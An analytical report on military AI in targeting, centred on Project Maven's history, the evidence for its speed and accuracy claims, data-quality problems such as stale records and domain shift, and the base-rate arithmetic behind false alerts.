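# Principles for Military AI: Data Quality, Human Decisions and Limits on Autonomy

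## What are the three principles, and which military systems do they apply to?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them, plan strikes and steer weapons. Some of these uses date from the 1980s, when the United States deployed two air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switched that mode on. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large numbers of examples rather than from a programmer's instructions, is newer. Armed forces want it largely because they collect far more data than their analysts can examine. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that a human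 analyst would need 85 years to identify everything in one day of its images. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to automate some of this kind of work.

Three lessons recur in studies of these uses:

- An AI system's output is only as good as the data it works from, and as the links between the databases that hold the data.
- People must make the decisions that need judgement.
- Explicit limits must fix in advance what a machine may do without asking.

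### How the principles depend on one another

A machine-learning system learns from training examples and then works on records and sensor feeds, and either kind of data can be bad. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the stock example of bad training data, a program that learns to recognise tanks from European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. Bad records cause errors even when the program has no flaws. If a file still lists a building as a barracks after the soldiers have left, an analyst working by hand may wrongly nominate it as a target once, but software can repeat the mistake for every user and on every list within seconds.

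People must use judgement when data cannot settle a question. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to explain why more data will not always help. Enough tosses can establish that a coin is fair, but they cannot predict the next toss. An enemy commander's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way, and he may also be trying to deceive. Data alone cannot answer other questions because they are not purely factual. For example, the law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and a person has to make that judgement.

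Operating limits are restrictions, set in advance, on where, when, for how long and against what a system may act. A Patriot crew has no time to deliberate when a missile is seconds away, so someone has to judge beforehand in which sector, and against what kind of object, the system may fire by itself.

An officer who approves a strike relies on what is on the screen, so even an attentive officer can make the wrong decision if a record is wrong. A boundary that a weapon may not cross protects the people behind it only if someone keeps the map accurate.

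All of this was also true of paper maps. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list among commanders' mistakes, happened without machine learning. The bombs hit the building that the planners had chosen, but it was the wrong one. The old lessons are worth restating because software changes how many targets a staff can process and how long it spends on each.

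### Terms

A *decision-support system* is software that gathers information, sorts it or recommends an action, and leaves the action to a person. For example, it might draw a box around a shape in a satellite image, and an analyst then decides whether the shape is a rocket launcher. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in its automatic mode is an example. Automation alone does not make a weapon autonomous. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles steered themselves by matching the terrain below against stored maps, but people had chosen their targets.

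The two classes are less distinct in practice than by definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a decision-support system by six functions: it ingests data, generates information for a particular user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and connects directly to existing systems. Automating the steps after a decision brings the software close to the use of force. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units, but it counts as decision support because a human approves them first.

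That arrangement puts a *human in the loop*, meaning the system acts only after a person approves the particular action. For example, an officer approves one target, and the order then goes to the battery. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a ship's crew lets Aegis engage incoming missiles but stays ready to stop it.

*Tempo* is how fast a force moves from information to decision to action, compared with its opponent. A battery that needs ten minutes to fire has a better tempo than a launcher that needs fifteen to pack up and leave. *Precision* is how close a weapon lands to its aim point, whether or not the target was chosen correctly. A guided bomb that strikes the intended corner of a roof is precise, and so were the bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after it was mistaken for a different building.

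*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. An analyst shows this bias by accepting a box that the software drew incorrectly, and equally by skipping over a truck because the software drew no box around it.

All three principles apply to both decision support systems and autonomous weapons, but their importance differs. Data quality and human judgement matter most in decision support, where a person still has to act, while limits are most important for autonomous weapons because there may be nobody to consult after activation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that a criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another, and they include logistics and office software in this warning. The rules also differ between the two classes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons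 does not cover decision support, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

### The targeting cycle, step by step

The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide the cycle differently. The six steps below follow Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. Suppose a rocket launcher stands at the edge of a wood.

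1. Identify. Someone has to notice the launcher and recognise it for what it is. AI enters here most heavily, through computer vision: software that picks out objects in images and highlights them for an analyst.
2. Locate. The force needs coordinates good enough for a weapon. Software can put satellite, drone and radar data on one map and spare people the copying of figures from one system to the next, which is slow and breeds errors.
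3. Filter to lawful targets. People ask whether the launcher is a military objective and whom an attack would harm. Software can compare the position with a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If nobody entered the school, the screen looks the same as it would for an empty field.
4. Prioritise. Software can sort targets by the threat they pose. Whether this launcher matters more than a fuel depot depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.
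5. Assign to a firing unit. Software can suggest which unit is best able to engage, if it has data on its own side.
6. Fire. After approval the software transmits the order, and a decision-support system's part in the strike is over.

Step 5 shows why links between databases matter as much as the records themselves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine planning software that needs aircraft for a particular cruise missile. It finds a squadron with two suitable F-35s and two available pilots. The squadron's own files record whether those pilots are currently qualified for that missile, but unless someone has connected the files, a planner has to ask. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to such data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

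At step 6, an autonomous weapon that chooses among objects after launch identifies, locates and prioritises targets again by itself, perhaps in seconds. No lawyer or commander is present for this second round, so the operating limits set before launch must already exclude anything they want to rule out.

Air & Space Forces Magazine lists a different six steps for the US Air Force: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This version is better for moving targets and includes assessment after the engagement, while Probasco's has the advantage of making the legal filter a separate step. Assessment matters in either version because the Maven Smart System also stores battle damage reports, and an error in one leaves later planners with a wrong record.

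### CSET's considerations for commanders

In April 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a guide to decision-support systems for commanders that develops much the same lessons. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* is its earlier conference version. The guide groups the considerations under scope, data, and how people and machines work together.

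Scope concerns what a system is for, and whether its users know. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a given spot has one job, which testers can check. Problems arise when conditions change or when users ask a system to predict the future. A program that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston might not do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. Probasco and colleagues trust predictions of where a ballistic missile will land, because the physics is known, but distrust predictions of uprisings. Even weather, which obeys physical laws and is measured constantly, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead.

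They worry in particular about products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as all-purpose assistants. In some early demonstrations, one program identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, drafted plans and sent commands to an uncrewed vehicle. A program with so many uses is hard to test, and its conversational manner encourages users to try tasks that testers didn't cover.

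The guide distinguishes data quality from skew and scarcity. One sensor can send so many reports from a single area that both software and staff give that area too much weight. A clever enemy hides its activity or plants false signs. Some events are also rare. Historians can offer a few hundred examples of uprisings at most, while there are vastly more observations of weather. When examples are this scarce, Probasco and colleagues prefer traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on knowledge of the particular case. They do not ask commanders to wait for complete information, and they cite General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the information to decide, but by 70 per cent is likely to be deciding too late.

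The human side covers automation bias and the wording of the output. For example, a system can display a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it can report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The underlying figures may be identical, but the second wording makes it easier for the reader to question whether this case resembles the others. Organisations have biases as well. When software speeds up one part of the work, a headquarters may cut the people and hours that the rest still needs.

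CSET recommends five measures, all of which concern people and procedures rather than code. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system; train and formally qualify its operators; recertify units continuously; appoint an officer responsible for AI, on the model of existing safety officers; and record errors and harms. These measures match the three principles closely but not exactly, because "scope" here limits the questions that software may answer, whereas operating limits restrict what a weapon may do. An earlier CSET paper, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, explicitly links limits to judgement by recommending restrictions on AI's role in decisions to preserve human judgement.

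The framework is stronger as advice than as evidence. Many of the examples in the conference version are civilian (floods, weather, and shopping forecasts that failed in the pandemic). They make the mechanisms believable but don't show how often they operate in war. Probasco and colleagues also don't report a trial of whether units that adopt the five measures make fewer mistakes.

### What case studies can and cannot show

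Little public information exists about military AI, and many of the people who supply it have a stake in it. For her study of the Maven Smart System, Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She leaves quotations unattributed to protect the speakers and withholds operational details because the system is in use. She also chose Maven as an example of success, to learn what success had required. Soldiers said that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse and that developers then improved it. Their account is encouraging but includes no error rates.

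Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had unusually direct access to Maven, but they still name classification as a limit on their analysis. Researchers further from the programme have less information. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy forces them to make educated guesses about some systems, and they observe that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing.

Officials' assurances also require careful reading. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was describing policy during a campaign, and his statement doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target. Critics' accounts have the opposite slant and similar gaps. Probasco and colleagues took the claim that Israeli oversight of AI-generated targets loosened after October 2023 from a magazine report, not from Israeli records.

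A well-documented case can still show how an error happens. If investigators trace a wrong strike to a stale record, they establish that stale records can cause wrong strikes, and they may be able to identify which of the six steps let the error through. But they cannot calculate an error rate from one case. That would require a count of correct strikes, which armed forces seldom publish, and a comparison with a staff that had no such software and might have hit the same building anyway. Public cases also overrepresent showcases and disasters. Experiments can supply the missing comparisons, but participants know that nobody will die, so they may act differently than they would in war.

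## How much speed and precision has AI brought to military targeting?

Most published figures on AI in targeting come from one American programme, Project Maven, and most of them concern how quickly a staff handles targets. Faster handling is different from more accurate identification or a more accurate weapon, although officials and journalists often take these figures as evidence of precision too. Handling is faster if a rocket launcher's position reaches a gun battery in one minute instead of an hour. Identification is more accurate if the object at that position is more often a rocket launcher. A weapon is more accurate if its shell lands closer to the aim point. A staff can make one of these gains without the others. If it mistakes a tractor for a launcher and passes on the position within a minute, an accurate gun will hit the tractor.

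The Maven figures are fairly good evidence of faster handling. Their evidence on identification is mixed, and the software did worse than human analysts in the one published comparison. The figures don't measure weapon accuracy.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven to deal with a backlog of drone video. In 2011 US drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of video, about 37 years' worth, according to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, who then led US Special Operations Command. In 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from small drones in Baghdad and asked who was analysing it, but nobody was. A Pentagon working group studied the problem for two months and recommended commercial computer vision. In spring 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up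 a team to apply it, which Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran day to day.

The team's official task was to sort video for intelligence analysts. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book on the programme, Manson (2026) writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI for targeting as well.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the team's first product, which recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, went to the Middle East that December. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that analysts in a Somalia trial soon stopped using the software. It processed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked far too much. The analysts tried again after the team sent someone who knew their work, and the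 software eventually detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen. Even so, Manson says, it stayed "extremely shonky" for years.

Cukor also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a dot, read its coordinates and order a strike. He hoped Google would build it, but after employees protested against working on war, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. He turned to Palantir, whose pilot version became the Maven Smart System. Its first big operational test came in 2022, when US European Command and staff from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian equipment in Ukraine and pass the locations to Ukrainian forces.

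The software has since spread through the US military. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*) and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, a formally approved programme in the defence budget. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). This growth shows that commanders or their superiors want the software, but it is weak evidence of the software's accuracy.

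### What the software does for a targeting cell

A targeting cell is the group in a headquarters that takes targets through the targeting cycle. Before Maven, its members consulted separate terminals for drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and sometimes carried printouts from one to another. Cukor has said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled in March 2026 that people moved detections by hand through "eight or nine systems". In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gave the number as "six, eight, ten". These figures are recollections rather than counts, but they all describe the work of bringing data together.

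The Maven Smart System displays data from many sources on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version in 2024. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Someone in the targeting cell checks the detection and opens a list of aircraft or batteries that could strike the target, which the software ranks by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The approved order goes out from the same screen, where the cell also watches the result.

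Large language models, a later addition, answer questions in ordinary English, digest documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that these models speed up the steps around a decision but do not find the targets in the imagery.

Most of these functions reduce searching, copying and waiting. Only the coloured boxes directly concern what an object is, and the software does not steer weapons in flight.

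### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The best-known evidence of faster targeting comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army sends to crises at short notice. In late 2020 the Corps began Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers practise the targeting cycle, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. The exercises were timed to match a 90-day development cycle in which programmers changed the software, soldiers tried it and reported problems, and the programmers changed it again.

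The Corps was both the subject of Probasco's study and a partner in it, supplying data from the system under an agreement with CSET and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. An outsider could hardly have done the study without the Corps's help, but her main result needs an independent check.

Probasco reports that the Corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell, which many officers regard as the most efficient in US military history, drew on more than 2,000 staff.

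Probasco does not define "performance" and publishes no counts of targets or timings for either cell. The Iraq cell worked in a war, against an enemy who hid and moved, while the Corps fired at practice targets. The figure of 20 also leaves out people who made the small cell possible, including those who labelled the training images and wrote the algorithms, and several company engineers whom Probasco's team watched helping soldiers use the system during an exercise. Satellites and military networks also improved between 2003 and 2023, with or without AI.

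Even so, it is much easier to believe that the saving was large than that it was exactly a hundredfold. Suppose half of the 2,000 people did work that the Corps's cell left to contractors, and a real war would need ten times as many people as an exercise. Two hundred people would then be doing the work of a thousand, which is still a fivefold saving.

A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour also comes from the Corps. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that firing units will make that many "high-quality decisions", counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. She does not report that any exercise reached this rate. Army Times stated the hope a little more strongly in its headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

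Probasco is more interested in how an army managed to build useful software than in these numbers. She calls it more of an organisational feat than a technical one. Much of the credit goes to officers she describes as "trilingual" because they understood the technology, military operations and government contracting. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the development for the Corps, was a career artilleryman with a detailed knowledge of army contracts. Cukor had supervised acquisition officers. Their knowledge of contracting let the team set goals instead of fixed requirements, give two companies the same task and drop the one that did worse. At least 21 companies took part.

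Repeated trials with users were the other main factor. Company engineers sat beside soldiers in exercises and went with them on deployments. Early on, one soldier said bluntly that AI for artillery didn't work. Later the soldiers became more discerning and switched off particular algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. This habit is useful, but it depends on users noticing the decline.

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps and later Central Command, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, not by whether the developers had met milestones. Probasco counts this among the reasons for success because it left the developers free to change direction. His focus on efficiency is probably also one reason the published results are mostly about speed.

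CSET has since argued that similar software could bring comparable improvements to ammunition resupply and to the 72-hour cycle in which air forces plan their daily sorties. Nobody has yet shown such gains in either process.

### Where the other figures come from

People cite several other figures alongside the Scarlet Dragon comparison, and most of them come from one person speaking to one audience. For example, the figure of about 80 targets an hour, compared with 30, comes from an officer describing his own work in *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson's February 2024 article in Bloomberg Businessweek.

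| Figure | First source | Kind of evidence | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people matching a cell of 2,000 | The Corps's exercises, in Probasco (2024) | Exercise result without published counts | Describes an older version of the software |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, in Probasco (2024) | Goal | No reported exercise has reached it |
| 743 minutes cut to under one | Brigadier General John Cogbill, in Army Times (2024) | Timing in exercises, as an officer reported it | Leaves little more to gain at this step |
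| 80 targets an hour against 30 | One officer, in Bloomberg (2024) | Participant's estimate | Overtaken by later versions |
| Under 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | One unnamed official, in Manson (2026) | Insider's estimate | Current claim, without published data |
| 60% of objects recognised against 84% for analysts | Tests, in Bloomberg (2024) | Measurement, without a published method | Old, with no newer pair to replace it |

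The 743 minutes, a little over 12 hours, date from the first Scarlet Dragon trial in 2020. An algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of the Corps's base in North Carolina, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Cogbill, the Corps's deputy commander, was timing the "digital target pass", the transfer of the data, which doesn't include the time a commander needs to decide whether to fire. By August 2024 the transfer took less than a minute. This is a real improvement, but it is measured from the first trial of a new digital link, not from the Army's methods before Maven. An observer with a radio can call in artillery fire within minutes.

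The officer who could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it had 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. He may have saved the time because the software prepared each file better or because he checked less, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson has described an artillery targeter who started as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

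The largest numbers come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven. In Manson's book, the official says that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could *hit* from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media writes that the system could *process* that many, and CSIS describes the same statement as a fivefold increase in targeting *speed*. These are very different claims, because a headquarters can process 5,000 targets by sorting files, but hitting them takes thousands of weapons and the aircraft or launchers to deliver them.

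People also seem to be counting different things, since a thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour for the entire US military, roughly half of what one officer said he could sign off alone. The wartime record doesn't establish how much AI speeds up targeting either. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, but Manson told Hendrix that this "doesn't have to be because of AI". A force that has prepared a target list for years can strike many targets on the first day.

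Central Command says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Without knowing which processes, nobody can say how much of the targeting cycle this affects. For example, searching intercepted messages might well take seconds now, while legal review takes as long as before.

The accounts agree that AI has sped up targeting but give little indication of how much. Soldiers, officials and contractors have all seen people stop copying data between machines, which very likely saved some time.

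### Does the software identify targets more accurately?

In the only published comparison between Maven and human analysts, the software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. Bloomberg reported both figures in early 2024, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises its reporting. The summary doesn't specify what kinds of object the tests included or how often the software flagged something harmless.

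Accounts of the first version differ even more. Shultz and Clarke report that its detections were only around 50 per cent accurate, with many false positives, and that it had trouble telling men, women and children apart. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reports about 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week into combat trials. The two figures may come from different drones, places or scoring methods. Without a common test, the figures of 50, 80 and 60 per cent cannot establish a trend.

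Maven's accuracy also depended heavily on terrain and season. Manson told The Wire China that the accuracy of algorithms trained on desert scenes fell to 30 per cent or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Detection scores there dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, and began to recover only after the team collected new satellite images and retrained the models.

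A program that recognises fewer objects than an analyst can still be useful, because it can look at far more images. If 1,000 rocket launchers were spread evenly across a region and analysts had time to examine a tenth of the imagery, they would find 84 launchers at a recognition rate of 84 per cent. Software that scanned all the imagery would find 600 at a rate of 60 per cent. Analysts could then check the software's detections and discard false ones, such as tractors. Maven's developers hoped it would work this way, and this is a good argument for using the software. But the software finds more launchers because it covers more imagery. It still misses 400, and analysts who check only its detections will miss them too.

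There is little newer evidence. The Maven team began collecting images of Chinese ships in 2023, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still below what anyone would want, and that on a boat with one camera, a little spray on the lens can disrupt tracking. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises and that it speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its reason is that users can validate the AI's labels on screen, but this doesn't show that busy users do so. Computer vision has advanced since early 2024, so the 60 per cent figure is probably out of date. The evidence lacks a new test in which the current software and trained analysts examine the same images.

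Faster handling of targets can't substitute for a published measure of precision. Suppose that 5 per cent of the targets an officer approves are mistakes. At 30 approvals an hour he makes three mistakes every two hours, and at 80 he makes eight. His accuracy has not changed, but more than twice as many people may die by mistake. Faster handling could also reduce mistakes. If analysts really did spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data, a headquarters could use some of the time saved to examine each target more carefully. The published figures do not record how often commanders choose to do this.

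### Does it make weapons more accurate?

Kurilla praised the digital tools in Scarlet Dragon for improving the "speed and precision of targeting teams". A team can be precise in the sense of being careful, but a strike's precision depends mainly on the weapon's guidance and the quality of the coordinates.

Precision-guided weapons are decades older than Maven. Work saw them as an earlier source of American advantage, with AI and autonomy as the next. He also distinguished between "autonomy at rest", a digital system that finds targets and acts as mission control, and "autonomy on the move", AI aboard drones and weapons. The Maven Smart System is the first kind. Onboard AI can make a weapon more accurate, as with drones that steer themselves in the last phase of flight, but a faster targeting cell is not evidence that weapons have become more accurate.

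The software may indirectly improve precision a little, because a machine that transfers coordinates will not swap two digits as a tired sergeant might. But none of the Maven figures measures how far a weapon landed from its aim point, and speed is separate from precision. The Marines' missile hit the inflatable tank in 2020 after a data transfer that took more than 12 hours, and cutting the transfer to a minute could not have made that missile more accurate.

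Speed often determines whether a mobile target, such as a tank, is still at the aim point when a strike arrives. This is the best reason to count faster handling as helping to hit the right target. Striking a building sooner brings no such benefit because the building doesn't move, and identifying it as the right target depends on a correct record of its use.

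## What makes military data good enough to act on?

The record of a building's use can be *stale*, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. Stale records are one of several data problems that can mislead a headquarters, and these problems need different remedies. A better program may extract more information from a blurred image, but it cannot correct an outdated record without another source of information.

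How good the data must be also depends on what someone will do with it. A doubtful detection may be enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look but far from enough to justify firing a missile.

### From sensor to recommendation

Suppose an army wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone video and suggests which battery should fire at them. The work has five stages: collection, labelling, training, fusion and display.

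The army must first collect the data, and it will have plenty of video of roads and fields but little of launchers, because there are few of them and their crews hide them. *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), a primer by a Marine officer, contrasts this with civilian AI, whose developers could draw on thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds or stop signs. Coverage is also skewed. If drones mostly follow roads, the software may learn that launchers are usually near roads. CSET warns that commanders also struggle to get accurate data on their own forces. A database may hold a battery's position to the metre but an ammunition count from yesterday morning, so the software could recommend a battery with nothing left to fire.

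People have to mark what each object in the video is. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they had individually labelled more than 150,000 images for Project Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The project needed so many because the same truck looks different from another altitude or angle, or at a lower resolution. Some of the labellers were airmen waiting for their security clearances. If a labeller marks fuel lorries as launchers, the program learns the mistake, and testers may not notice it if the same person also labelled the test images.

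In training, the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If the examples are too similar, it can fit them so closely that it misclassifies anything new. Even a well-trained program can lose accuracy in conditions unlike those it was trained on, a problem called *domain shift*. Maven's poor scores in the green Philippines and in Ukrainian snow were examples, but a much smaller change can be enough. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that recognised a surface-to-surface missile well under perfect conditions. After what the article calls a subtle tweak, which involved a different sensor angle, the program was right only about a quarter of the time, but its confidence remained at 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said of the 2021 test, as Air Force Times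 recalled in 2026. A program calculates its confidence from what it learned in training, so the number can stay high in conditions that the training left out.

Fusion combines the detection with radar tracks, intercepted signals, no-strike lists and the positions of the army's own batteries. The software has to work out whether two reports concern one launcher or two, which is difficult if the reports use different place names or clocks. When databases stay separate, a force can miss facts about its own behaviour. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, describes how US forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data platform in 2011. The combined data showed that they had raided one location at least 20 times.

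*Data integration* means linking separate databases and sensors so that a fact recorded in one reaches the users of the others. It matters most for corrections. Suppose an analyst notes in one database that a barracks has become a clinic. If the targeting database copied the old entry last year and isn't updated when the original changes, its users still see a barracks. The US military reportedly missed a note of this kind before the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Decoder.

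Finally, the result appears on a screen as a coloured box or a line in a ranked list. The age of the image and the doubts of the analyst who first examined it can easily be lost before then, so a file from last week looks the same as one from ten years ago. The number of detections on the screen also depends on the confidence threshold, so two analysts can see very different results from the same video. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, told a conference in 2018 that operators could move a "slide rule" of confidence. C4ISRNET reported that some might view only detections the software rated at 80 per cent or higher, while others might go down to 20 per cent to catch things that a person would normally miss.

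An enemy can tamper with the data before a program learns from it, which is called poisoning, or deceive the finished program, which can be simpler. Whitty cites researchers who made a program misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it. He also suggests using camouflage to make equipment look different in war from how it looked when the other side collected its training images. The tank that an algorithm found in the first Scarlet Dragon trial was an inflatable one used for target practice, and an enemy could use inflatable tanks as decoys. Most of Whitty's examples come from laboratories and civilian images, so they show that such attacks are possible but not that they are common in war.

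### How Maven's developers retrained its video models

Maven's developers encountered domain shift when analysts first used the software on live video in the field in December 2017. They had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent of the time just over a week into the trial.

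In between, the team had revised the algorithm six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, explained why in a fuller copy of the same article on UAS Vision. The new area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, and there were animals running around that were new to the software. An analyst would hardly notice such differences, but a program that can label only people, vehicles and buildings may label a goat as a person.

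Floyd later explained that analysts could report the software's errors, such as labelling a palm tree as a person, by pressing a button marked "train AI" on their screen. The system then saved the frames before and after that moment. Staff outside the theatre relabelled them, developers retrained the model, and the team sent the new version back. This took about a day, sometimes less, which was faster than the team had expected. Floyd said that staff in Africa Command, where the first algorithm went, had retrained it six times in five days. He was probably describing the same trial, although the press had placed it in the Middle East.

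Going from 60 to 80 per cent halves the errors, which is a lot for one week. But the figures come from press reports on a programme that was keen to show results, and nobody has published the test behind them. The improvement is also specific to one place. Floyd expected to need separate algorithms for different regions, so each new deployment could require another round of labelling.

The button is more useful for removing false alarms than for finding missed objects, because an analyst who overlooks an object without a box has no reason to press it.

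Kraus, by contrast, writes that more than half of the early software's detections were wrong. Both figures could be right, because a program can classify most objects correctly even if most of its detections are false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a drone survey covers 10,000 objects. One hundred of them are rocket launchers, and the other 9,900 are tractors, lorries and sheds. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else.

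- It flags 90 launchers and misses 10.
- It also flags 198 harmless objects, which is 2 per cent of 9,900.
- The analyst receives 288 alerts, of which 90, or 31 per cent, are real.

The detector classifies 97.9 per cent of the 10,000 objects correctly, but more than two-thirds of its alerts are false. A developer could truthfully quote the first figure and an analyst the second. A similar difference in measurement may explain the conflicting accounts of Maven, although the sources don't give the counts needed to check.

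In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are launchers, *d* the share of launchers that the detector finds, and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on *p*, which the developer cannot control. If the same survey area held only 10 launchers, the detector would flag 9 of them along with about 200 other objects, and only 4 per cent of its alerts would be real. A trial on a range full of targets can therefore make a detector look far more reliable than it will be in a district with few. Domain shift also lowers this share. If unfamiliar terrain raises the rate of wrong flags from 2 to 5 per cent, the share of real alerts in the original example drops from 31 to 15 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to software that rates people, such as Israel's Lavender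 system, wherever most of the people it rates are not fighters.

Whether 31 per cent is good enough depends on the next step. If the army sends a drone to look at each of the 288 objects, it finds a launcher on about one visit in three, which is far less work than searching all 10,000. If it fires at each of them, it fires at 198 harmless objects. Analysts can improve the 31 per cent by checking the alerts first. If they reject 95 per cent of the false alerts and keep 95 per cent of the real ones, they will pass on about 86 launchers and 10 harmless objects, so nearly 90 per cent will be real. But this assumes that they have information the software didn't have. If they look at the same blurred frame, a tractor that looked like a launcher to the software may well look like one to them.

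Improving a model doesn't fix errors in a list of fixed targets if the model takes the list as given. Suppose a staff has a list of 1,000 buildings, and 1 per cent of them are former barracks that are now clinics, shops or homes. If the force strikes every building and nobody catches the errors, it hits ten wrong buildings, even if the model matches every set of coordinates and chooses a suitable weapon each time. Only new information about the buildings can help. Software could supply some of it by spotting a playground in a recent photograph, but somebody has to take the photograph and set the software to look for playgrounds.

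### Raven Sentry

An American-led project in Afghanistan tried to predict what people would do, which CSET regards with more suspicion than spotting vehicles. Spahr (2024) describes the project from the inside in *Raven Sentry*. He was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at NATO's headquarters in Kabul until July 2020, while the team was building the system.

By late 2019 the United States was withdrawing troops. Its remaining forces had fewer contacts with the population, surveillance aircraft were leaving for other regions, and fewer analysts were available. Insurgents took advantage by attacking government centres. The intelligence staff wanted software to find signs of attacks on district and provincial centres at least 48 hours ahead.

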